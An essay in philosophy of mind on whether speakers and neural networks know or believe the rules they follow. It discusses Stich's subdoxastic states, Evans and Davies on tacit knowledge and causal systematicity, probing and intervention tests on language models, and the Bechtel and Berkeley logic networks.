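Stich argues that the dispute is about more than the word "belief". If the old boundary separates states that work differently, applying "belief" to all of them would only force psychologists to invent a new term for the states we used to call beliefs. He also thinks Harman needs the boundary, because it is hard to say what a perceiver believes when light strikes his retina. The obvious answer is that he believes his retina is being stimulated in a certain way, but Harman concedes that most people know nothing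 about that. Harman suggests instead that the stimulations represent something that may be impossible to put into words. Stich answers that any proposed sentence would meet the same difficulty, because the perceiver would have no access to the supposed belief and could hardly reason with it. If we stop insisting that the state is a belief, its content can be quite ordinary.

Stich seems to have the stronger argument. We could adopt Harman's usage, but it would not let us predict more about a speaker or a network. If we learned that a network "believes" the agreement rule in Harman's sense, we would still have no reason to expect the network to use the rule for anything but verbs.

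### How isolated is isolated?

Stich says that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated, and Marley-Payne objects in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that everyday mental states meet the integration test only imperfectly. The access test has similar trouble with people whose behaviour conflicts with what they sincerely say. Marley-Payne opposes intellectualism, his name for the view that such people believe what they say.

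Richard, in *What Isn't a Belief?*, presses the point about integration with examples that Skidelsky (2007) reports in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*. Someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and that Clemens is asleep, without concluding that there will be trouble. Her two genuine beliefs fail to combine, even though "Twain is asleep" and "Clemens is asleep" are true in exactly the same circumstances. Perhaps the stored rule r fails to combine with "if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken" for a similar reason. The language system may store r in a format that doesn't match the r in the conditional.

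That may well explain the speaker's failure, but it doesn't make her stored rule much more like a belief. The belief that Clemens is asleep can still combine with any number of others, such as the belief that if Clemens is asleep we should keep our voices down, whereas a rule in the language system's own format can combine with far fewer things outside language.

Richard also questions whether subdoxastic states are isolated. The state that registers disparity causes a belief that some dots look nearer. This belief can lead to almost any other, so if we treat the two steps as one pattern of inference, the disparity state can too. Stich allows for this by saying that the state leads *directly* to only a few beliefs, but Richard can fairly ask for a principled way to count steps.

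One answer is to follow the particular information a state carries instead of counting the beliefs it helps cause. Suppose a viewer believes that she will win a prize if the two dots are displaced by exactly the amount her visual system has registered. She sees the depth and can reason about it, yet she doesn't conclude that she has won, because the amount of displacement isn't available to her reasoning. The test, then, is whether the state's content is available for further reasoning, not just whether the state helps cause many beliefs. The result may still be a matter of degree. Grammatical rules would be near one end of the scale and mothers' maiden names near the other, but a network's states may not fall so clearly to one side.

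If a state can have one of the two marks without the other, we also need to know which mark makes it a belief. Declan Smithies adapts the Chomsky example to test this in a blog post that shares Stich's title and summarizes part of Smithies's 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*. He first imagines someone who is disposed to judge that p when she considers the question. She also believes that if p then Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. She seems irrational. Smithies takes this to show that she believes p, because only a belief could commit her to the inference.

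Smithies then reverses the case. A representation of p leads someone to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, although she is not disposed to judge that p. She seems irrational too, because she draws a conclusion without accepting the premise, and Smithies infers that the representation isn't a belief. On his view, access therefore determines whether a representation is a belief. In support, he observes more generally that a person isn't irrational if her language system represents a principle she rejects, but would be if she believed both the principle and its negation.

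The second case is less persuasive than the first. One might equally say that the person believes p without realizing it, as psychoanalysts say of their patients. The choice matters because by access Smithies means access to conscious experience. He holds that a creature without consciousness could have mental representations but no beliefs. If he is right, no experiment on the causes of a network's outputs could show that it believes a rule unless there were also reason to think the network conscious. Stich's tests of access concern both report and awareness, and only the part about report translates easily into an experiment on a language model.

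### Whether the content is conceptual

In *Tacit knowledge and subdoxastic states* (1989), Martin Davies proposed that beliefs have conceptual content and subdoxastic states do not, and he thought this difference underlay both marks. Skidelsky sets out Davies's reasoning in detail before rejecting it.

Davies raised three objections to the requirement that beliefs be accessible to consciousness. First, if a repressed belief is exempt because a mechanism blocks access to it, someone could claim that a mechanism blocks our access to grammar too. Second, people regularly infer q from p and "if p then q" without being able to state the general rule they are following, yet this rule belongs to the system of beliefs if anything does. Third, a subdoxastic state might be felt consciously, for instance as a twinge, and this wouldn't make it a belief.

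Davies thought that grammatical rules, too, probably exist in the head as processes and not as states that represent them. Skidelsky replies that a process needs something to work on, so there will still be linguistic states for the distinction to classify. In a network, the activations are the obvious states, but a rule might exist only in how the weights turn one activation into the next. If so, a probe would have no stored rule to find, and no state would be a belief in the rule, integrated or not.

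The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* explains that nonconceptual content is defined by contrast with conceptual content, which beliefs and desires are the standard examples of states having. Davies drew the contrast using the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which holds that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G of which she has a conception. If you can think that the soup is hot and that the road is long, you can also think that the road is hot, even if you rarely have reason to.

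Beliefs and subdoxastic states, taken together, do not satisfy this condition. A woman may believe that her cat is hungry while her visual system represents a dot as displaced on her retina. If she has no concept of retinal displacement, she can't think that the cat is displaced in that way, and the system that measures displacement may have no information about the cat. The states within a particular subsystem might happen to satisfy the condition, but Davies held that subdoxastic states don't have to.

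This would explain why Stich's two marks go together. Someone can think about a content only if she has the concepts in it, and those concepts also let her combine it with her other beliefs. The explanation also supports Barrios's view that ordinary speakers cannot believe a rule about c-command, since they lack that concept.

Skidelsky's main objection is that if nonconceptual content made a state subdoxastic, perceptual experiences would be subdoxastic too. Many philosophers, including Davies, hold that experience has nonconceptual content because, for example, people can distinguish far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. But consciously seeing a shade of green is nothing like having an unnoticed measurement of disparity in the visual system.

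Davies could reply that he meant his test only to separate beliefs and similar attitudes from information processing, not to classify experiences. Skidelsky thinks this would make the test trivial. But this restriction matters little for stored rules. If all beliefs have conceptual content and the stored rule doesn't, then the stored rule isn't a belief, however we classify the experience of seeing green.

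Skidelsky would prefer to distinguish states of a whole person, such as beliefs and experiences, from states of the person's subsystems. This distinction handles her examples well, but it is less clear how to apply it to a network. The natural way to find out whether a state belongs to the whole network or to one component is to check how widely the rest of the network can use it, which reintroduces inferential integration or something very close to it.

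### Knowledge without belief

Stich's argument is about belief. Even if it succeeds, the conclusion that speakers don't know their grammar needs the further premise that knowing a rule requires believing it. The traditional analysis of knowledge includes this requirement, but Stich doesn't defend it in his article. When he grants Chomsky's view in *Empiricism, Innateness, and Linguistic Universals* (1978), he treats internally representing a grammar as "essentially the same" as tacitly knowing its rules. Together, the two articles allow for tacit knowledge of rules that the knower does not believe.

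Some philosophers have denied that knowledge requires belief, even in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the analysis of knowledge describes an example from Colin Radford, in which Albert takes a quiz on English history. He doesn't think he knows when Queen Elizabeth died, but he answers correctly, and he gets many other questions right in the same way. Radford held that Albert doesn't believe the date he gives but still knows it, because he learned it and never forgot it.

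Many people would say instead that Albert believes the date without much confidence, or that he doesn't really know it. Even if Radford is right, Albert can state the date when asked and then work out how long ago it was, though he lacks confidence in it. A speaker relies on a stored rule all day but can't state it or reason with it. Radford's example might therefore show that knowledge doesn't require belief without giving any reason to think that storing a rule is knowledge.

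The remaining option is to treat tacit knowledge as a different condition from belief, with its own requirements. Chomsky's term "cognize" allows for this, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense that Davies defined in 1990. Someone who takes this view can accept everything Stich says about belief, but she needs to state other requirements for tacit knowledge, because otherwise every measurement in the visual system will count as knowledge.

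### What a network would have to do

If knowing a rule requires believing it, Stich's marks of belief suggest what to look for in a network. Access requires more than a correct answer to "Do English verbs agree with their subjects?" A language model might answer correctly because its training text included grammar books, while a separate mechanism chose its verbs. It would then resemble the linguist, who has the rule both as a belief and in her language system. To meet Stich's standard, the state responsible for the model's verb choices would also have to be responsible for its answer.

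Researchers could test this by altering the mechanism so that verbs agreed with the nearest noun, without giving the model any new text about grammar, and then asking the model about the rule again. If it still gave the textbook answer, that answer probably came from somewhere other than the mechanism. Training might instead have blocked an accurate report, as repression is supposed to do in a patient, but that explanation would need its own evidence.

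Integration requires the same state to work with information unrelated to verbs. One could tell the model that if English verbs agree with their subjects, the password is "heron", and then ask for the password. A correct reply would be evidence of integration only if it depended on the mechanism that selects verbs and the model could do the same with many different conditionals. One could also test whether new information affects the mechanism, by telling the model about an imaginary dialect in which verbs agree with the nearest noun and asking it to write in that dialect. The test would be whether this changed how the original mechanism worked or the model bypassed it.

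These tests cannot be run on a network trained for a narrower task. The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict the number of the next verb could answer only "singular" or "plural", so it could not report a rule or draw a conclusion about anything else, however accurate its predictions were.

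## Two readers who give the same answers from different causes

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed that knowing a rule without believing it requires a particular kind of inner cause. On Davies's version, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single inner mechanism, which he calls a causal common factor, helps produce every output that the rule covers. The system needn't be aware of this mechanism, and the mechanism needn't combine with the system's beliefs, so tacit knowledge can fail both of Stich's tests for belief.

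Two systems can behave identically even though only one contains such a mechanism. Evans and Davies could therefore appeal to inner causes to answer a challenge the philosopher W. V. Quine had put to Chomsky.

### Fitting and guiding

In 1970 Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. A rule guides behaviour if the rule helps to cause it, and Quine thought this happens only when the person knows the rule and can state it. Grammar-book rules might guide Danish schoolchildren learning English, whereas the speech of most native speakers merely fits those rules.

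Chomsky needed rules that guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine objected that more than one set of rules will fit the same speech. Suppose that in one grammar, a present-tense verb takes "-s" if its subject is "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun, and otherwise has no ending. In another, the verb has no ending if its subject is "I", "you", "we", "they" or a plural noun, and otherwise takes "-s". Both grammars give the same verb form for every subject. If a speaker can't state either grammar, what could make it true that she follows one and not the other?

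More examples can show which of two rules a network uses only if the rules give different answers in some case. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It might be relying on whether the ears are pointy or floppy, or on whether the pupils are slitted or round. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which. No sentence could do the same for the two grammars of "-s", because they give the same answer for every sentence.

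Chomsky replied that every science has to choose between theories that fit the same data, and that linguists can look for other kinds of evidence. Most philosophers think this answers Quine, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that it does not. The reply is at least incomplete, because other evidence can help only if there is some fact about the speaker for it to support. Evans tried to say what that fact could be.

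### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 Evans described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means bald, "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of the language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. A shorter theory has 21. Ten give what the names refer to, ten give what the predicates apply to, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences.

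Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains how Evans chose between them. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if she has a certain disposition: when she hears "a" with any predicate she understands, she judges the sentence true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Evans used "disposition" to mean an underlying state that causes these judgments, not just a pattern in them. A speaker who matches the shorter theory has 20 such states, one for each word. Two of them help explain her reaction to any given sentence, and each helps explain her reactions to ten sentences. A speaker who matches the longer theory has 100 separate states.

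These speakers should differ in how they learn and forget. Someone who has learned "Fa", "Fb" and "Ga" may understand "Gb" on first hearing it if she has a state for each word, but not if she has one for each sentence. If illness destroys the state for "a" in a speaker with a state for each word, she should lose all ten sentences that contain it. Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would show which kind of speaker someone is. Wright replies that we would accept such an account only if it explained this evidence about learning and loss, so we need the evidence first.

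Evans did not think these states were beliefs. He compared them to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A woman who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from her family, or take small daily doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat's state leads only to avoidance. Likewise, the state for "a" seems to be used only to produce judgments about sentences containing "a". This is close to Stich's point about integration, though Evans gives desires a larger role.

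Wright thinks this argument probably defeats the view that speakers believe the axioms, but he has several objections to what Evans put in its place. One is that 20 states cannot match 21 axioms. Nothing in the speaker corresponds to the axiom about combining a name with a predicate, although the theory would be useless without it. Davies asked in the title of a 1987 article whether this five per cent difference can matter. It would matter if speakers had a separate mechanism for combining words, because a speaker whose mechanism was damaged would lose all 100 sentences but might still be able to say whom "a" refers to. If there were no such mechanism, she would be better described by a theory with 20 axioms, in which each predicate's axiom says how to combine it with a name.

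Wright also asks why anyone who cares about causes should prefer the shorter theory. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single state of the speaker helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing "a". This would describe the causal structure without mentioning any knowledge of what "a" refers to.

But the note leaves out what the state contributes. A state involved in all ten sentences might affect only how quickly she responds to them. The axiom adds that the state makes each sentence about John, whatever the predicate, and this predicts how she will understand "a" when she learns an eleventh predicate. If we added this to the note, the note would contain the axiom.

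### Syst and List

Davies developed the idea with an example about reading aloud. Suppose a script has only three-letter strings, each made up of any of five consonants, then any of five vowels, then any of five final consonants. That gives 125 strings, which might include "bat" and "bag". Fifteen rules are enough to pronounce them all, one for each letter in each place. Each rule covers 25 strings. For example, the rule that an initial "b" has the sound /b/ applies with every combination of the five vowels and five final consonants.

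Two imaginary readers, Syst and List, pronounce all 125 strings correctly. Syst derives each pronunciation from the letters, using one mechanism for each rule. List has memorized the 125 pronunciations individually and retrieves them as if from a look-up table. Both readers conform to all fifteen rules, but according to Davies only Syst has tacit knowledge of them.

Brain damage could reveal the difference. If Syst lost the mechanism for initial "b", Syst would have trouble with all 25 strings that begin with "b". If Syst also lost the mechanism for "a", the total would be 45, not 50, because five strings contain both letters. List, by contrast, could forget "bat" and still remember "bag".

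Relearning could also distinguish the two readers. Suppose both have lost every string that begins with "b", and a teacher tells them how to pronounce "bat". Syst still has the rules for "a" and "t", so it can work out how "b" is pronounced and recover the other 24 strings without further help. List recovers only "bat" and has to be taught each of the other 24 strings separately.

A single injury can be misleading, though. If List stored its strings alphabetically, damage to one small region might destroy all the "b" strings at once, even though they share no mechanism. A researcher could detect this with smaller injuries. One might remove "bat" from List and leave its neighbours intact, whereas no part of Syst's "b" mechanism serves only "bat".

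### Probing a look-up table

Now suppose List is a neural network with a layer of 125 units. When List reads "bat", the unit for "bat" has the value 1 and the other 124 have the value 0. A linear probe can decode from this layer's activations whether the string begins with "b".

Only one number in the activation is nonzero, so the probe's weighted sum is just its weight for the current string. Let the weight be 4 for the 25 strings that begin with "b" and −4 for the other 100, and let the probe's added constant be 0. The probe then outputs σ(4), or about 0.98, for every string that begins with "b" and σ(−4), or about 0.02, for every other string, so it classifies all 125 correctly.

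The probe could do equally well with meaningless labels. If a researcher tossed a coin to label each string "heads" or "tails", a weight of 4 or −4 for each string would again give a perfect score. There are 2¹²⁵ ways of labelling the strings, or about 4 × 10³⁷, and this probe can learn all of them. Its success with "begins with b" is therefore no evidence that List treats those strings alike. Researchers also use random labels to check real probes, in what they call control tasks.

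Testing the probe on new strings exposes the problem. Suppose the researcher trains it on 100 strings and holds back 25, five of which begin with "b". Training changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, and the units for the 25 held-back strings are always 0 during training, so their weights never change. If all the weights started at 0, the total for each new string is just the constant, which training has pushed below zero because 80 of the 100 training strings don't begin with "b". The probe therefore answers "no" to all 25 new strings, scoring 80% but missing all five that begin with "b".

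The probe would have passed on a different layer. Suppose List also has an earlier layer of fifteen units, one for each letter in each place, so that "bat" switches on three of them. A probe on this layer can put a large weight on the unit for initial "b" and classify the new strings perfectly. It would also fail to fit almost any random labelling, since it has only fifteen weights to adjust.

But the network is still a look-up table. Each unit in the layer of 125 adds up the values of its own three letters and switches on only if the total is above 2.5. The word "bat" gives the "bat" unit a total of 3, which switches it on, and the "bag" unit a total of 2, which leaves it off. The "bat" unit then triggers the stored pronunciation of "bat". The probe on the earlier layer shows how the network codes its input, which could be exactly the same in Syst, but it doesn't show how the network gets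 from letters to sounds.

To find that out, a researcher could disable parts of the network and count how many outputs change. Disabling the "bat" unit in List changes one output, while disabling the mechanism in Syst that links initial "b" to /b/ changes 25. Syst would probably still produce the rest of each string, turning "bat" into "at", whereas List would lose the whole of "bat".

The researcher has to disable the right part. Switching off the input unit for initial "b" would affect 25 strings in *both* networks, since none of List's "b" units could then reach a total of 3, but this only removes the first letter from the input. A count of 25 supports the claim of a common mechanism only if the intervention leaves the coding of the input intact and disables something between the input and the output. A count of 0 isn't conclusive either, because a network may have a second mechanism that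 does the same work when the first one fails.

### Davies's three conditions

In 1989, Davies wrote about connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's neural networks. In a 1990 article, he set out what such a network would need in order to have tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding's account of that article gives three conditions.

The condition of *semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. Syst's inputs represent letters and its outputs represent sounds. Budding thinks language models meet this condition easily, because the words they take in and produce have conventional meanings.

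The main condition for tacitly knowing a rule is *causal systematicity*, which requires that inputs and outputs that follow a common pattern also have a common causal explanation, "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". Syst meets this condition and List does not. Nobody needs to be able to read the rule off the mechanism, so a rule can count as tacitly known even if it exists only in how a network's weights turn one activation into the next. Budding adds that the mechanism need not have a meaning that people could describe.

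A process is causally systematic only relative to a particular pattern. A third reader could treat the first two letters of each string as one unit, with 25 mechanisms for openings such as "ba" and "be" and five for the final letters. Disabling the "ba" mechanism would change five outputs. This reader has a causal common factor for "ba" but none for initial "b", because five separate mechanisms handle the openings that start with "b". On Davies's view it tacitly knows a different set of rules from Syst, although it pronounces all 125 strings in the same way. This is the kind of fact Quine asked for. Of all the rules that fit a system's behaviour, the system tacitly knows the ones that match its mechanisms.

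Davies's answer is less clearly helpful for the two grammars of "-s". The same circuit could implement either, and it is hard to think of an intervention whose result would favour one of them. Perhaps they are two ways of stating one rule. The answer works best when different rules would split the computation differently.

The condition of *syntactic structure* concerns the inputs. If one mechanism handles all 25 strings that begin with "b", those strings must share some property that triggers it. Davies calls this a syntactic property, meaning a physical rather than grammatical feature of the input that determines its effects. In the networks described above, the active unit for initial "b" would be such a property. Davies also took causal systematicity to support Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses inner symbols with a sentence-like structure. Schröder,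 in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, replies that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support this conclusion, because an input can have a feature that triggers the right mechanism without being anything like a sentence.

### Coffee in two contexts

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet the condition of syntactic structure. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. The pattern for a word may then vary with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" will probably differ from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single pattern that all inputs about coffee share. Davies thought there could be no common mechanism without a shared property to trigger it, and so no tacit knowledge of any rule about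 coffee.

His argument was part of a wider debate that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988 about whether connectionist networks could explain the systematicity of thought. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses of "systematicity of thought" and argues that the conflict Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between systematicity and connectionism was only apparent. But it also identifies a harder version of their challenge that connectionist networks still do not meet.

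Budding accepts the conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity but proposes relaxing the one about syntactic structure. In a language model, words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. She argues that inputs with similar meanings therefore only need to be near one another in the space of embeddings, rather than share an identical property, because nearby inputs tend to go through the same processing. Her main evidence is that when researchers edited a fact in a model, its answers to paraphrased questions usually changed too.

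Budding seems right that Davies asked for too much if he wanted identical patterns, but nearness is a poor substitute. "Key" and "keys" have similar meanings and occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably close together, yet the agreement rule has to treat them differently. It also has to treat "keys" and "elephants" alike, although they are much less similar.

Distributed networks may be able to meet a condition closer to Davies's original one. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. The activation for "coffee" is (3, 1, 5) in "drinking coffee" and (1, 3, −2) in "a cup of coffee", and the activation for "tea" in "drinking tea" is (1, −1, 5). The two "coffee" activations differ in every position. They are about 7.5 units apart, while the activations in "drinking coffee" and "drinking tea" are only about 2.8 units apart, so grouping by distance would put those two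 together. But the first two numbers add up to 4 for both occurrences of "coffee" and to 0 for "tea". A later unit that computes this sum will respond to "coffee" in the same way in both contexts. The sum is a physical property that the two "coffee" activations share, and it determines the later unit's response.

Linear probes are designed to detect this kind of property. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) would find it, so a good probe score on new examples is some evidence that a distributed network has a shared property of the kind Davies required. But showing that a later mechanism responds to that property requires an intervention like Hao and Linzen's on BERT.

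The coffee example is also weaker for modern language models. Many of them start by giving each word the same embedding wherever it occurs, and later layers adjust it to fit the context, so there is usually a shared pattern for "coffee" at the start. This doesn't show whether there is also a shared pattern for a rule about plural nouns, which has to cover many different words.

Another reason for caution about Budding's proposal is that her examples of "semantic rules" are mostly single facts, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A look-up table with one entry for each fact, triggered by any sufficiently similar question, could satisfy her conditions, because the entry for the Eiffel Tower would be a causal common factor for all the paraphrases of that question. The table would have no mechanism connecting one fact with another. A system might therefore meet Budding's conditions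 and have tacit knowledge of many separate facts without having any rule that produces *different* answers for different cases, as the rule for initial "b" does.

### Networks that are neither Syst nor List

Schröder objects that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. If Davies was right about coffee, neither kind of system has a causal common factor, so neither has tacit knowledge of the rules. But a distributed network that has learned 100 of the 125 strings may pronounce the other 25 correctly, while List can't pronounce a string it hasn't stored.

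A criterion that overlooks this difference seems to miss something that matters for knowing a rule. Schröder proposes a revised account of causal systematicity, which he connects with the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. In a metal, for instance, the same free electrons carry both heat and electric current. Similarly, one set of weights might be responsible for all fifteen letter-sound rules without a separate part for each.

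Counting the outputs that change is harder in such a network. Disabling one unit might slightly alter the pronunciation of all 125 strings, or spoil the pronunciation of 40 that have no letter in common. In one sense every weight is a common factor for every string, but Davies can't have meant that, because the network would then count as knowing any rule at all. A mechanism for initial "b" has to affect how the network pronounces the 25 strings that begin with "b" and have little effect on the other 100.

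Intervening on a direction in activation space might meet this standard even when intervening on a single unit does not. In the coffee example, a researcher could lower the sum of the first two numbers from 4 to 0 and leave the third unchanged. If this altered the model's answers about coffee in many contexts and hardly affected anything else, it would be reasonable to say that those answers have a common mechanism, even though the same units also had other functions. How many exceptions to allow is a matter of judgment. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, which has some exceptions, would be somewhere between Syst and the reader with separate mechanisms for "ba" and "be".

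### Cranes, pigeons and the word "knowledge"

A match between a theory and a system's inner causes can't be enough for tacit knowledge. A crane adjusts its wings to changes in the wind, and some of the structures responsible will be involved in many manoeuvres. An aerodynamic theory with one principle for each of these structures might describe the bird very well. If tacit knowledge required nothing more, the crane would tacitly know aerodynamics. Evans's definition avoids this result because it is about hearers who make judgments about sentences, but his appeal to underlying causes doesn't explain why judgments should be special.

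Davies's condition of semantic description explains it better. The angle of a crane's wing doesn't represent anything, so a principle relating wind speed to wing angle isn't a rule that takes the crane from one representation to another. The same explanation works for the cyclist who obeys the equations of motion. It is less convincing for the crane if its nervous system represents wind speed and then represents a wing position to aim for. The principle would then relate two representations, perhaps through a common mechanism.

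Wright discusses the similar case of homing pigeons, which find their way back from unfamiliar places. To explain this, one might devise a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and outputs a direction to fly, and then find out how the bird's nervous system embodies the program. Wright calls the idea that pigeons know such a theory "ludicrous", but he thinks the same kind of explanation might suit speakers and their language. He admits that philosophers would first have to clarify what it means for a system to "embody" information. On this approach, one could accept everything Davies says about mechanisms and stop using the word "knowledge".

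Budding keeps the word "knowledge" mainly because Davies and others have used it, and she leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. She wants to explain what models do and predict the effects of interventions. Davies's criterion is useful for that, whatever we call the result. If Syst has a common mechanism, we can predict that changing the sound it gives to "b" in one string will change it in 24 others.

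Even someone who thinks knowledge doesn't require belief has good reason not to treat the criterion as a complete account of knowing a rule. A reader could be just like Syst except that its mechanism for initial "b" always produces /d/, so that it reads "bat" as "dat". Disabling this mechanism would affect 25 outputs, and its inputs and outputs would represent letters and sounds. It would satisfy all three of Davies's conditions for the rule that an initial "b" has the sound /d/. But that rule is false of the script, and nobody can know what is false. Similarly, a transformer that makes every verb agree with the most recent noun could satisfy the conditions for a rule that is false of English.

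This problem may hardly arise for a person's own language, because the rules she follows help determine what her language is. If she has always pronounced "b" as /d/, perhaps that is how her dialect works. But a network that reads an existing script, or learns about any other subject with its own standards of correctness, can have a systematic mechanism for the wrong rule. Interventions can show which rule the network's mechanisms follow, but showing that it knows the rule also requires establishing that the rule is true and that the network didn't arrive at it by luck.

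## A network that judges logical arguments

Modus ponens lets a reasoner infer q from the premises "if p then q" and p. Hardly anyone doubts that it is a good rule, so a network that followed it would not be following a false one. People also need it to do much with their other beliefs. Stich's test of inferential integration presupposes it. The linguist who believes r, and also believes that if r then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, uses modus ponens to conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The question is whether she must also believe modus ponens.

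### Achilles's notebook

Lewis Carroll's answer is a short comic dialogue from 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles writes down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept that too, and writes it in the notebook as C. The Tortoise accepts C, but points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still doubt that if all three are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this down as D. Months later he has written a thousand and one steps and is still adding more, without having reached the conclusion.

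Once C is in the notebook, the step to Z is an ordinary case of modus ponens. The Tortoise treats permission to take the step as one more premise, but adding premises, however many, is not the same as taking the step. De Sousa (1991) concludes in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* that no system can turn every rule it conforms to into an explicit premise. At some point its parts must work in a certain way because of the laws of nature. He borrows the philosopher Robert Cummins's distinction between describing a process and causing it. For example, a cook can carry out a recipe that is not written down anywhere, even in the cook's head.

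So a person can reason in accordance with modus ponens without believing it. Logic teachers do believe it, but they can't be relying on that belief to get from premises to conclusions, or they would face the same regress as Achilles. If someone can know modus ponens without believing it, we should look for that knowledge in the process that turns premises into conclusions. In the 1990s, researchers thought they had found something like it in a small neural network.

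### Twelve forms and 576 arguments

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen designed the task in 1991, partly because of what Bechtel had seen while teaching logic. *Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) reports that students who had read the rules and heard them explained still confused modus ponens with the fallacy of affirming the consequent ("If p then q; q; therefore p"). Some changed correct homework answers to wrong ones while the class went over the solutions. The students improved gradually with practice, which seemed to Bechtel and Abrahamsen more like learning to recognize patterns than memorizing a rule.

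The task uses six valid argument forms, each paired with its own invalid form. Modus ponens and modus tollens ("If p then q; not q; therefore not p") begin with a conditional. The alternative syllogism begins with "p or q" and the disjunctive syllogism with "not both p and q", and each has two valid versions. The letters p and q stand for two different sentences from A, B, C and D, either of which may be negated. With 12 ordered pairs of letters and four combinations of negations, there are 48 arguments of each form and 576 in all.

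The network receives an argument as 14 binary digits. "If A then not C; not C; therefore A" becomes 0 01 11 1 11 for the first premise, 1 11 for the second and 0 01 for the conclusion. Each single digit shows whether the letter after it is negated. Each pair stands for a letter, except the 11 in the middle of the first premise, which stands for "if ... then". Three output units encode the type of argument and whether it is valid.

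Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own network had two layers of ten hidden units, the units between input and output. After 3,000 passes through 192 of the arguments, it judged all of them correctly. It also got 139 of 192 new ones right, or 72% (the book misprints this as 76%). Guessing would get 12.5%. After further training on both sets together, it got 161 of the remaining 192 right, or 84%. This is much better than a look-up table could do, though the new arguments only recombined familiar letters in familiar forms. Bechtel and Abrahamsen did not analyse the hidden units, so they couldn't say how the network judged the arguments.

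### Reading the bands

István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and three colleagues did that analysis in 1995, on a network of their own with a single layer of ten hidden units. They trained it on all 576 arguments. Berkeley describes the method in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* It depends on an unusual kind of unit called a value unit, which responds most strongly to one particular total input and less to anything higher or lower. Its activation follows a bell curve,

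a = exp(−π(n − μ)²),

where n is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs and μ is the total it responds to most.

The researchers froze the trained weights, presented every argument again and recorded the activation of each hidden unit. They plotted each unit's 576 values along a line. In many units the values fell into separate clusters, which the researchers called bands. For each band they looked for "definite features", meaning an input digit that was the same for every argument in the band, or two digits that always matched or always differed.

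Hidden unit 8 was the clearest case. Its 576 values formed three bands of 192, one for each connective, with mean activations of 0.03 for "or", 0.11 for "if ... then" and 0.82 for "not both". A unit that responded only to the two digits for the connective could produce similar means. Suppose it had made-up weights of 0.25 and −1.1 for those digits, and μ were 0. "Not both" (10) would give an n of 0.25 and an activation of 0.82, "or" (01) would give −1.1 and 0.02, and "if ... then" (11) would give −0.85 and 0.10.

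Most units were harder to label. In unit 3, a band near zero contained 456 arguments and had no definite features. A band around 0.99 contained arguments in which the first letter of the first premise reappeared in the conclusion and the second letter reappeared in the second premise, as in "If A then B; B; therefore A".

The most striking result came from looking at all ten units together. Every valid modus ponens argument produced the same combination of bands, with units 2, 7 and 8 in their B bands and the other seven in their A bands. Berkeley and his colleagues collected the definite features of these bands and compared them with the textbook rule:

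| Condition for a valid modus ponens | Textbook rule | Network's "rule" |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if ... then" | yes | yes |
| The "if" part and the second premise have the same letter | yes | yes |
| They are both negated or both not negated | yes | yes |
| The "then" part and the conclusion have the same letter | yes | yes |
| They are both negated or both not negated | yes | no |

Berkeley calls the two "close to identical". He attributes the difference to the limited training set, which never required the last condition.

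### What the match shows

This shows more than a probe would, because the researchers found the bands in the recorded activations and then looked for what the arguments in each band had in common, whereas a probe is a classifier trained to find a property chosen in advance. All 48 valid modus ponens arguments produced the same combination of bands, though a network that stored its answers separately could have had a different pattern for each. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley went on to argue in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997) that the inside of a network can have "a very classical appearance", meaning it can look like a system that manipulates symbols by rules, and still offer a new theory of how people think.

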